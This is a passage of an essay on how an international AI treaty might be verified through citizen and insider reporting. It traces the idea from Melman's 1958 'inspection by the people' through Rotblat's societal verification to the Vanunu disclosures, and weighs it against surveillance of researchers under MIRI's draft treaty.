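# Societal verification and insider reporting as alternatives to state surveillance of AI work

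## What an AI treaty would have to check, and why that points to surveillance

In societal verification, citizens, scientists and employees help police an arms-control treaty by reporting violations to an international body, even when the violator is their own government. The idea dates from 1958 and has reappeared in draft agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of what an AI treaty might forbid is work that a few people can do at a keyboard, and the most direct way for a government to check such work is to watch the people who could do it.

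### How states check a treaty

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep its rules. It is difficult when a party has legitimate reasons for secrecy. In *AI Verification*, the governance researcher Ben Harack (2026) places AI among the harder things to verify, because the industry is vast, the technology is complex, and both states and companies have secrets to protect. States fear that rivals will find weak points in their military and industrial systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead of competitors.

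A state can check some parts of another state's compliance without access to that state's territory. It can use its own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which are called national technical means. The ABM treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Later nuclear treaties used similar wording, as does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty on AI.

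On-site inspections vary widely in what inspectors may see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at former missile factories could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, has far wider access and supplements its visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

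Technical monitoring of AI work means checking it through chips, sensors, network devices, data-centre records and remote sensing. The newest form is designed to keep the data secret. The owner of private data runs an agreed piece of code on it, and the other side receives the result and assurance that the right code ran on the right data, but never sees the data. Harack prefers this to human observation because both sides can examine every byte of the code beforehand, whereas nobody can make an inspector forget what they saw. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated such an exchange. Harack thinks existing hardware is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not count on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

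### Where international talks stand

As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting AI training or research is in force, and the United Nations is still discussing whether to have a framework at all. On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year and establish independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that cooperation would mean agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

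The United States and China have gone somewhat further between themselves. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

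Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A dialogue, an incident channel and a shared principle are useful, but none of them lets either government check what the other is doing.

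### What shows from outside and what does not

There is no such treaty, so this section uses a detailed draft as its example. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They do not expect governments to sign it soon. In the conference version, published in July 2026 under the same title, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) still wrote that the political will was missing. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft proposes gradual steps, with secure channels between officials coming well before verifiable limits on training. The September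 agreement on an incident channel would be one of those early steps.

The draft's hardware rules cover things that are large and hard to hide. States would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They would also move every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Frontier training takes thousands of such chips. Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, so inspectors could start counting chips at a handful of factories. Outside observers can also measure the power a big data centre draws and the heat it gives off.

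Limits on hardware would not work for long by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, and its developers could then train it without anyone's permission. A single advance can also cut the requirement sharply, as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did by a factor of about seven. If a treaty capped training runs but did not cover research, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller machines, eventually including home computers.

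So the draft also has rules on what people do, and breaking these leaves less physical evidence. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They are less hopeful about a small one, because work on an alternative approach to machine intelligence might take only a few people and hardware that anyone can buy. Rules on autonomy, such as the principle that Trump and Xi agreed to in Shenzhen, raise the same difficulty. A weapon that waits for a human decision and one that does not may differ only in their software, which analysts cannot see in satellite photographs.

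Hardware checks can still catch some forbidden research indirectly. Inspectors would confirm that permitted mid-sized training runs used only approved methods, perhaps from a fixed list, and would treat an unfamiliar algorithm as evidence that someone had done restricted research. This check is sensible, but it works only once researchers bring an idea into a monitored facility, so it would miss ideas they develop on paper or test on a machine too small to be monitored.

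### Checks on researchers

Article VIII of the MIRI draft defines the research that states would restrict. It covers four areas:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, where they would greatly raise capability or cut the computation needed;
- ways of spreading training across scattered machines, or of slipping under the treaty's thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

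Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal so long as it did not advance general capabilities. An international technical body would sort restricted work into "Controlled" research, which states would monitor and open to review, and "Banned" research, which they would have to prevent. Funding, teaching, supervising or publishing banned research would also break the agreement. The technical body could redraw these categories as the field changed. That flexibility is probably unavoidable, but it could make it hard for a researcher to know whether a colleague's project was currently legal.

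Article IX, on enforcement, would have each state assign a domestic agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations, and provide a secure place to report accidental discoveries. The draft also proposes international checks that would directly affect people.

Interviews come first in its list. American and Chinese officials would question people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it, much as IAEA inspectors already interview plant operators on some visits. The draft lets the researcher's home state oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". This may protect a scientist from bullying or from questions about trade secrets, but it also lets the government hear every answer, so a scientist with something to disclose about that government is unlikely to do so.

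The authorities would also monitor the same researchers' employment. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which governments founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. The precedent fits only in part, because the centre mainly provided paid jobs, while monitoring employment offers researchers nothing. Another version of the text, *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, provides for monitoring researchers' "employment status and whereabouts", which would mean tracking their movements as well as their jobs.

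Finally, the United States and China would place embedded auditors in selected organisations, where they would stay instead of visiting. The candidate organisations are former AI laboratories and projects whose work is hard to tell apart from restricted research.

### How many people that could mean

The burden of such checks depends on whom the authorities count as close to restricted research. Scher and colleagues estimate the sizes of several pools of people. They claim that the pool of top researchers is small enough for states to follow a significant fraction of it, though they do not propose watching everyone in these pools.

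| Group | Estimated size | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of one Amazon laboratory would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 people credited on six models, rounded up for companies that publish no usable figures |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An attendance estimate |
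| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 896,000 staff at ten companies, in all kinds of jobs |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site, students of an online course |

The number of officials needed rises sharply from one row to the next. If an interview takes two officials one working day and each person is interviewed once a year, about 45 full-time officials could cover the 5,000 researchers, but the million hardware workers would need about 9,000. That overstates the need, because the million includes everyone on the payroll of conglomerates such as Samsung and Huawei. Scher and colleagues think the crucial hardware researchers may number only a few thousand. They also suggest a cheaper option for the hardware industry, which is to monitor companies rather than individuals.

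The short lists could miss the project that most easily escapes hardware checks, a small one with an unconventional method, because the people behind it may never have worked for a leading company. To be sure of catching them, a government would have to move down the table, towards the groups where individual monitoring becomes mass surveillance. A register of people also does not account for research by AI systems. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much on their own, but warned that monitoring would get harder as capabilities grew. With each further advance, a list of human researchers covers less of the research being done.

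Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the tracking of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a handful of people in control of a superintelligence would hold more power than any treaty agency. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency. Readers who share their view of the danger may find this persuasive, but the argument supports accepting some surveillance without establishing how much the treaty needs.

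Article X of the draft would protect whistleblowers and allow inspections based on credible information, but Scher and colleagues treat whistleblowers as a supplement to interviews, employment records and auditors. Insider reports could instead replace some of that surveillance. A government confident that someone inside a hidden project would speak up would have less reason to record where thousands of innocent researchers work and travel. But auditors can investigate whether or not staff are willing to talk, while a report arrives only if someone knows of the violation, recognises it as one, and dares to pass it on. When no report comes, the inspecting body cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or everyone was too frightened to report it.

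## Inspection by the people: the 1958 proposal and what it requires

The first proposal that a treaty should rely on such reports concerned ballistic missiles. In January 1957 Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, began a study of whether international inspectors could police a ban on making major weapons. He and his colleagues concluded that inspectors could use instruments to detect nuclear explosions and high-altitude missile tests from a distance, and could watch the few factories able to supply the machine tools for precision gyroscopes. But rocket builders could switch fuels, guidance electronics often used parts that any good radio shop sold, and a government could hide finished weapons before the inspectors arrived. Two of the researchers tried to reconstruct a Midwestern factory's past output from its inputs, but their margin of error was probably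 too wide to expose a secret stockpile.

### One leak among thousands

Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, therefore turned from the weapons to the people who would have to make them. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger land areas. Each missile took about 400,000 hours of labour, so a secret force of that size would need between 40,000 and 80,000 person-years of work. Each also had 20,000 to 30,000 components, which somebody had to make, test, pack, move and store. The work needed almost every skilled trade, and Melman argued that "defection by even one man" would reveal the programme. Inspectors would need only a few true details to know where to look, and the knowledge that anyone might talk would deter some governments from trying.

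He called the method "inspection by the people". The treaty would make it each citizen's explicit duty to report violations to the international inspectorate. The inspectorate would get broadcasting time and newspaper space in every member country to explain the treaty and list signs of a violation, such as parts machined to unusual tolerances or weapons work in a university workshop. The inspectorate would also guarantee the safety of people who came forward.

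Melman's own historical cases complicate this argument. His book describes two secret arms programmes that succeeded, one in Weimar Germany and one in the Jewish community of Palestine under British rule. He acknowledged that successful programmes of this kind had typically involved many people. In both Germany and Palestine, a government or shadow government ran the work, and much of the population sympathised with it. Melman concluded that evasion depends on an "evasion mentality", a shared belief that breaking the agreement is right. Having more participants therefore makes a leak more likely only if some of them disapprove, which is why he gave public education such a large role.

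According to a footnote in the book, someone suggested to Melman that an international agency should monitor ideologies and political discussion in each country and treat efforts to spread an evasion mentality as an alarm signal. That reasoning can thus lead to surveillance of opinion, in a scheme whose attraction was that citizens would volunteer what they knew.

Melman saw two further limits. In many American industries, people already worked on parts without knowing their purpose, which would suit a secret programme. And a government that ruled by terror might compel silence even from people who resented it. He thought inspectors in the Soviet bloc might have to depend almost entirely on their own monitoring.

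### Bohn, Clark and Sohn, Szilard and Khrushchev

Lewis Bohn reached a similar idea independently. In RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960), he proposed looking for violations "in people, not in places". Inspectors would seek out people at any level who knew of a violation. The method was attractive for its breadth, because people can know about almost any action a treaty might limit, including actions that instruments cannot detect. Bohn offered it as a supplement to physical inspection.

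He was stricter than Melman about the law. Every member government would have to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide a violation from the international agency. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation. This provision is shrewd because outsiders can easily tell whether a government has told its citizens about a law, even if they cannot see into its laboratories.

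The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn put the idea into treaty language as part of a plan to rewrite the United Nations Charter. Their clause required anyone with information about a violation to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. It promised informants rewards, and asylum for themselves and their families, and it forbade any nation to penalise a person or organisation, "directly or indirectly", for reporting. Most of the later discussion concerns whether anyone could keep these promises.

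In *On Disarmament*, the physicist Leo Szilard (1961) observed that any great power could leave a disarmament treaty whenever it stopped trusting the others. A government that wanted the treaty to last would therefore have to convince its rivals that it was not cheating, and it could choose how to do so. An American president might announce on television that any hidden bombs must be the work of over-zealous officials, call finding them a patriotic duty, and offer a large cash reward. This would let a citizen expose a government agency without feeling disloyal to the country. Szilard doubted that it would work in the Soviet Union, where people might not believe that any agency would act against orders.

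He also saw that citizens who searched for bombs and never found any would soon lose interest. To prevent this, he proposed what he called a game. The government would hide some bombs and rockets, using committees of three to seven people who could lie and threaten to protect the secret. For each hidden weapon, it would deposit a description in a sealed envelope with an international commission, mixed in with identical envelopes that held blank paper. Other countries would open a random sample of the envelopes to estimate how many weapons were hidden, then compare the estimate with the number that citizens had reported.

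Suppose, for illustration, that the commission holds 1,000 envelopes and that 10 out of a sample of 50 contain descriptions. The government has then hidden about 200 practice bombs. If citizens find 150 of them within two years, a real bomb has roughly one chance in four of staying hidden that long. This addresses the problem of silence because it measures how often people report when there is something to report. But it assumes that a government hides its practice bombs as well as it would hide real ones. A government that planned to cheat could keep its best site and its most loyal officers out of the exercise.

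The idea briefly seemed to have the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. At a question-and-answer session in September 1960, a scientist asked him whether he would agree to turn the whole population into an inspection force that reported to an international agency. Khrushchev replied that he accepted the proposal and was ready to sign it, according to a newspaper report quoted in *Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy, 1971).

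The promise was easy for Khrushchev to make. FAS's *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) recounts that he also shouted at the British prime minister from the floor of the General Assembly that he would accept any form of controls if the West accepted his disarmament proposals. But that summer his negotiators in Geneva had offered only three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, when the United States wanted twenty. Szilard spoke to Khrushchev in October and held further talks in Moscow in December. He was convinced afterward that the Soviet government would seriously consider relying on its citizens' reports, but unsure whether it could create the conditions in which Americans could trust those reports.

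### Portnoy's four conditions

Barry Portnoy returned to the idea in Cornell University's international law journal while the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear missiles. He drew on a similar list by the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung and argued that popular reporting needs four things at once: enough people must be willing to report, they must have a secure way to do it, a willing person must be likely to learn of a violation and recognise it, and the body that receives reports must be able to tell true reports from false ones.

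Portnoy thought citizens' willingness to report would be the hardest requirement to secure. He doubted that an international body could deliver rewards or guarantee a journey abroad against the wishes of a hostile government. He also doubted Bohn's proposal to make silence a crime. A government secretly breaking a treaty gives its citizens two contradictory instructions, one in the published law and one in practice, and Portnoy expected most people to respond by doing nothing, especially if new circumstances seemed to justify the violation. He put more trust in self-interest, because people who believed the treaty kept them and their country safe would have their own reasons to protect it.

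The second condition matters because the suspected government controls the territory between the witness and the inspectors. A willing witness can't help the inspectors without a safe way to reach them. Most early writers designed special channels for these reports, while Melman and Portnoy preferred the ordinary post, which inspectors could check by constantly sending test letters.

How many people would know about a violation depends on what the treaty forbids. If each superpower could keep well over a thousand missiles, a cheat would need a great many more to gain an advantage, and thousands of people would notice. If the limit were zero, a "small cabal" of scientists and politicians could gain an advantage with three or four warheads in suitcases. The people involved must also understand what they are looking at. Even the early V-2 rocket had more than 80,000 parts, and Portnoy asked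 how many of the people making them would know that they were contributing to a violation. Compartmentalisation, dividing work so that few participants know its full purpose, can leave only a handful of potential witnesses in a workforce of thousands. Portnoy suggested that the inspectorate describe suspicious activities in technical journals, so that a machinist or a chemist could recognise one piece of a larger scheme.

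Meeting the other three requirements creates the need to test reports. A system that many people trust and can easily reach will attract honest mistakes, and a cheating government could add deliberately false reports to exhaust the inspectors. Ambiguous reports could also cause repeated international crises, until the parties decided that the treaty was not worth the trouble. Portnoy thought that nobody had solved this problem, and sketched a procedure in which a rival state would first compare each report with its own intelligence.

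Despite these difficulties, Portnoy thought the method was particularly useful for early warning. Satellites and seismometers detect weapons when a state tests or deploys them, but people can notice the earlier research and production, and they can describe what a weapon does as well as how many there are. Early warning leaves more time to respond, and it is easier to persuade a government to give up a project before it has spent billions on it. Much of what the MIRI draft would forbid is research, so this part of Portnoy's case applies most directly to AI. His "small cabal" applies too, since very few people would know about the AI project that inspectors are least likely to find.

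Portnoy wanted the method to begin as a supplement to conventional verification. He feared that one state would insist on an on-site inspection to settle a citizen's report, and the other would see the demand as a pretext for spying. If the treaty depended on such reports, any such dispute could destroy it. With satellites and other means providing the main assurance, the two sides could learn to handle reports on smaller matters and rely on them more as confidence grew.

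He proposed a trial on MIRVs, missiles that each carry several warheads aimed at different targets. Satellite photographs do not show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, and an inspector would have to stand within a few feet to find out. Under his plan, the main check on the Soviet Union would be a ban on flight tests, and the main check on the United States would be the openness of its budgets and debates. Letters from citizens would add to both. UN staff would sort the mail, and either government could raise a worrying report in the talks already under way.

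To make the scheme acceptable, Portnoy would have let each government veto what the inspectorate told its citizens. But people need those messages to learn that the treaty exists, why it matters and what a violation looks like, so a government could use the veto to weaken two of his four conditions without tampering with any letters.

### What people told pollsters

The evidence on willingness comes mostly from one poll, which William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, organised for Melman's study in March 1958. Gallup's American institute, its affiliates abroad and a Japanese newspaper helped. Interviewers in six countries asked people whether they favoured a worldwide organisation to make sure, by regular inspections, that no nation made nuclear bombs and missiles. They then asked whether it should be each person's duty to report secret attempts to make them, and whether the respondent would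 personally report "someone" in their own country who was secretly attempting to make forbidden weapons.

| Country | People polled | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report personally (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
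| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

In the United States, support rose from one question to the next, although Evan had expected it to fall as the questions became more demanding. Americans who opposed inspection often said that nobody could trust the Russians, while those who would report a violation tended to say that citizens should obey the law. This is some reason to write the duty into law, at least in countries where people already respect the courts. In all six countries, people who worried more about a world war were also more willing to report.

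To find out what the answers meant, Evan put the same questions to two groups in New York. Of 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 84 per cent said they would report a violation, as did 59 per cent of 76 members of the American Legion, a patriotic veterans' organisation. The Legion result suggests that many people can imagine reporting a violation without being internationalists.

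Evan also found that 84 per cent of scientists and engineers would report, against 69 per cent of everyone else. The difference matters because scientists and engineers are the people most likely to recognise a violation. But the sample included only 51 of them, 43 of whom would report, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Evan also pooled the six countries for this comparison. If most of the 51 were American, they should be compared with the 80 per cent of Americans who would report, which would reduce the gap to about four percentage points.

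The wording of the third question is a more serious weakness. Portnoy pointed out that nobody knows how many respondents took "someone" to include their own government or a person acting on its orders. A respondent could as easily have pictured a criminal gang, and reporting a gang to an international office does not require the courage to defy the state. Melman considered evasion by a government, or by part of one, the more serious danger, and the poll may be weak evidence of whether people would report it.

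Evan himself warned that people may hold weak opinions on a new and hypothetical question, and that such opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. Melman replied, in effect, that the inspectorate would still have massive support if only half of those who said yes followed through. That is true of a random cross-section of the public, but it is less reassuring for a secret programme, whose managers choose the staff and would try to exclude anyone likely to talk.

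Galtung surveyed Norwegians in 1964, adding a seventh democracy to the list. Portnoy reports, without giving percentages, that an overwhelming share favoured inspection by the people and said they would take part. Neither survey included a communist country, and neither tested what people would do if taking part harmed them.

### Why interest faded

By 1971 politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea for about a decade, according to Portnoy. Kirk Bansak (2012), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributes this to the intensifying Cold War and to the arrival of reconnaissance satellites, which became a new focus for verification. A government can use a satellite to count missile silos without needing the other side's citizens to risk reporting them. The idea had also been part of plans for general and complete disarmament, which would have abolished most weapons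 under a much stronger United Nations. When governments lost interest in those plans, they lost interest in citizens' reporting too.

The idea of inspection by the people returned with the end of the Cold War. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project and spent decades campaigning for disarmament, wanted a treaty to eliminate nuclear weapons. In *Societal Verification*, Rotblat (1993) argued that verifying such a treaty would require citizens as well as technical instruments.

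### Rotblat's three premises

Rotblat's first premise is that instruments cannot verify a total ban on nuclear weapons with near-certainty. For other kinds of weapons, he wrote, states generally accept verification that is 90 to 95 per cent effective. Technical methods could also protect a treaty that cut nuclear arsenals to a few per cent of their size. Under a total ban, however, a state that kept even a few warheads could blackmail everyone else, so verification would have to be almost free of error, and citizens' reports would help detect what the instruments missed.

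Citizens can catch most of the violations that instruments miss if the two methods fail for different reasons. For example, if instruments miss one violation in twenty, and citizens miss one in five of those, only one in a hundred escapes both. When no weapons are allowed, the two methods may fail together, because a very small violation is hard for instruments to detect and also has few witnesses. Rotblat answered that even a hidden nuclear arsenal needs many specialists and complex facilities, which is more convincing for building new warheads than for keeping old ones. Melman had asked three teams of civilians to plan how to evade his inspection system. One team concluded that the most promising method was to hide weapons while the treaty was still coming into force, and it also described weapons that as few as six people could operate.

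The second premise is that reporting must be a legal right and a civic duty, written into the treaty and into each country's law. Otherwise a citizen who gives security information to foreigners commits a crime, perhaps treason. Rotblat expected governments to object that this infringed their sovereignty, and replied that every treaty does so to some degree. He noted that Britain's parliament had already accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own.

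A change in the law would remove one obstacle, because scientists would no longer be certain to go to prison for reporting a violation. But the courts and police who would uphold the right to report belong to the state that the report accuses. Citizens would also face the contradictory instructions that Portnoy described. A legal duty to report would also give the authorities a new reason to question people about their colleagues, since they could prosecute anyone who worked near a violation and said nothing.

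Rotblat's third premise is that societal verification needs a new loyalty, to mankind. He saw that reporting "carries with it the taint of disloyalty", and that groups from families to trade unions punish members who inform on them. But people loyal to a family or a town had learned to be loyal to a nation as well, because larger groups offered more security. Since nuclear weapons threatened everyone, he thought extending that loyalty to mankind was both necessary and possible. He expected scientists, who already worked across borders, to do so first.

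Critics can reasonably say that this asks for too much too soon. Rotblat assumed that governments would already want to abolish nuclear weapons and trust one another enough to negotiate, but such a world would have less need of informers than his own did. The new loyalty may also be unnecessary. Szilard and Portnoy both expected patriotism to provide much of the motive for reporting, since a citizen who believes that a secret weapons programme endangers the country can report it for the country's sake. The American Legion's answers to Evan's questions support this expectation.

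Loyalty to mankind can also lead people to violate an agreement or protect those who do. The people who secretly armed themselves in Palestine and Weimar Germany thought their national cause justified it, and a universal cause can be just as persuasive. Under an agreement like the MIRI draft, a researcher who expected superintelligence to end disease might break the ban, or keep a colleague's secret, out of the same loyalty that Rotblat hoped to encourage.

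## Citizens, whistleblowers, defectors and informants: who reports what to whom

Rotblat used the term "societal verification" for two activities that put different people at risk. In the first, ordinary citizens report violations they happen to learn of. In the second, which he called whistle-blowing, scientists and engineers monitor their own professions. They would keep a register of specialists and look for warning signs, such as an expert who stops publishing or a project that recruits more young engineers than its stated purpose requires. Rotblat thought they could do this "without appearing to spy on one's colleagues". Scientists on the register might disagree, since most of them would have done nothing wrong.

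He was equally loose in his examples of people who had already suffered for acting on their conscience. He named the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom the Soviet government exiled for his public criticism; Mordechai Vanunu, who told a newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons; and Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to Moscow. The Rosenbergs' case involved no treaty, and the recipient was a rival government that wanted its own bomb. Few states would sign a treaty that protected all these people.

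### Four questions about any report

These cases differ in four ways. The person may learn of the activity through work, by chance or from public data. They may accuse a state, an employer or a neighbour. They may report to an international body, a rival state, the press or the police. The law may treat reporting as a right, a duty or a crime.

| Activity | How the person knows | Whom they accuse | Who receives the report | Legal position |
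|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen reporting: a member of the public reports a suspected treaty violation | Usually by chance | Any violator, including their own state | An international body | A right and a duty in Rotblat's plan; often a crime today |
| Whistleblowing: someone discloses wrongdoing they learned of at work | Work | An employer or a state | A regulator, an international body or the press | Sometimes a right, but seldom for state secrets |
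| Defection: someone leaves for a rival state and takes their knowledge along | Usually work | The state they left | The rival's government | A crime at home |
| Spying: someone secretly gathers or passes on information for another state | Work or deliberate search | Often nobody | A rival state | A crime in the state spied on |
| Open-source investigation: an analyst draws conclusions from data that anyone can obtain | Public or commercial data | Usually a foreign state | The public and governments | Usually legal in open societies |
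| Informing: someone reports on other individuals to an authority with power over them | Work, family or neighbourhood | A colleague, relative or neighbour | The police, a security service or an employer | Often a duty, sometimes under threat |

One person can fit several of these categories. Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain from the Soviet germ-weapons organisation Biopreparat in 1989 and also exposed a treaty violation.

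Whether a report is legal depends largely on who receives it. *Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), a study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, describes the kind of laws that Rotblat's treaty would have to override. American law forbids anyone to give defence information to a person "not entitled to receive it" if the giver has reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Russia's 2012 treason law expressly covers helping an international organisation against Russia's security. China counts some scientific and technological information as state secrets. Such laws treat an inspecting body much like a foreign intelligence service.

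Citizen reporting and informing are easy to confuse because a government can make either one a duty. A citizen reporter tells an outside body about people who could punish the reporter, while an informant tells the authorities about people those authorities can punish. If an inspecting body passes a reported researcher's name to that researcher's own government, it turns the citizen reporter into an informant. This could easily happen under the MIRI draft, in which domestic agencies penalise violations and a violator may be a single scientist.

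### How the term came to include tweets and satellite pictures

Between 2011 and 2014, American officials and experts widened societal verification to include information that people had not intended as a report. Rose Gottemoeller, the US assistant secretary of state who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty with Russia, set out the idea in a Stanford lecture, *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud* (Gottemoeller, 2011). She asked how phones and social networks might help governments check compliance with treaties, and suggested that the public could either gather new information or leave traces for analysts to study.

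Gottemoeller imagined a "public verification challenge", in which a government would invite its own citizens to check that it had no extra missiles in the woods. Her model was a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in 2009. DARPA moored ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to whoever located them all first. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes by paying people who found balloons and the people who had recruited them. Gottemoeller recognized that a government might rig its challenge, that citizens might not be free to take part, and that they might fail to find missiles hidden in caves or underground sites.

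For the second, she cited Laila Shereen Sakr, a doctoral student whose software tracked Arabic-language tweets during the Libyan uprising. Certain words had surged just before one town fell, and when a similar surge appeared, Sakr predicted the fall of Tripoli to within a few hours. Gottemoeller hoped that similar methods might reveal unusual industrial activity and show governments where to point their satellites. *Mobilizing American Ingenuity To Strengthen National Security* (Gottemoeller, 2012) announced the State Department's follow-up, a public competition for ideas that offered up to $10,000. Gottemoeller also suggested that sensors in mobile phones could help detect violations, and Bansak imagined whole populations monitoring a nuclear test ban with a seismic app.

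The Nuclear Threat Initiative turned these suggestions into a definition. Two of its staff, Hinderstein and Hartigan (2012), first described societal verification as bringing "non-traditional stakeholders" into verification, a description broad enough to include whistleblowers. Two years later the organisation defined it as a process by which states or international organisations use information that individuals or expert communities generate, and explicitly excluded "the tasking of citizens to become whistleblowers or amateur spies".

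The study distinguished observing, which means collecting what people have already published, from mobilising, which means asking them to produce something new. A government can start observing at once, without a new treaty and without anyone breaking the law. Other experts can examine the same photograph or shipping record and dispute the conclusion, which they cannot do with a secret witness. Outside analysts also make it harder for a government to ignore or invent a violation.

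Crowdsourcing and public data lack the inside knowledge that led Melman and Rotblat to rely on people. DARPA put its balloons in public parks, in view of the road, and wanted people to find them, whereas a government hiding weapons tries to keep them from being found. Public data is also easy to misread. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites a study that used Chinese social media to conclude that China might have 3,000 nuclear weapons, and a collection of posts about Indian missile tests that included many posts about cricket.

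Open-source work also has a bias that a universal duty to report would not have. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a Princeton workshop, says that most of the analysts are in the United States and Western Europe and tend to examine countries that their own governments already suspect. Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan, an Indian contributor to a debate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, doubted that people in developing countries would take part at all. She argues that many of them see arms control as a Western instrument, and that officials might treat volunteers as a danger to national security (Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim, *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*).

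The new definition also weakened the case for protection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concluded that any law to protect people who report would have to exclude those who disclose classified information, because governments would never accept a law that covered them. It may well be right about the politics, but a secret weapons programme is classified almost by definition, so the exclusion would leave most of the people who could expose one unprotected.

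The older idea came up again while governments were negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) urged negotiators to include a "Rotblat clause" that would oblige citizens to report violations and would protect those who reported them, but the negotiators left it out.

### Vanunu and the plant under the desert

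Mordechai Vanunu worked from 1976 to 1985 at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. He was a technician in Machon 2, an underground plant that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. On two nights in September 1985 he secretly took about sixty photographs there. The centre laid him off that autumn, along with 180 others, and he left the country in January 1986 with the pictures and his notes.

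The London *Sunday Times* questioned Mordechai Vanunu for four weeks and asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to look for flaws in his story. It also showed the evidence to Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, and both men were convinced. The newspaper's *Revealed* (1986) reported that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the earlier estimates, and was almost certainly making thermonuclear ones. Israel had hidden the plant where Vanunu worked beneath a little-used building, and neither spy satellites nor the inspectors who visited in the 1960s had found it.

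Experts now broadly agree that Vanunu's information was genuine, but the newspaper's best-known figure was probably twice the true one. It said that Dimona produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. That number follows from Vanunu's count of nine plutonium "buttons" a week, each weighing 130 grams, over a working year of about 35 weeks. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, started instead from what he had said about the liquid flowing through the plant. Each litre held 0.175 grams of plutonium, and 20.9 litres passed every hour, around the clock, for 242 days:

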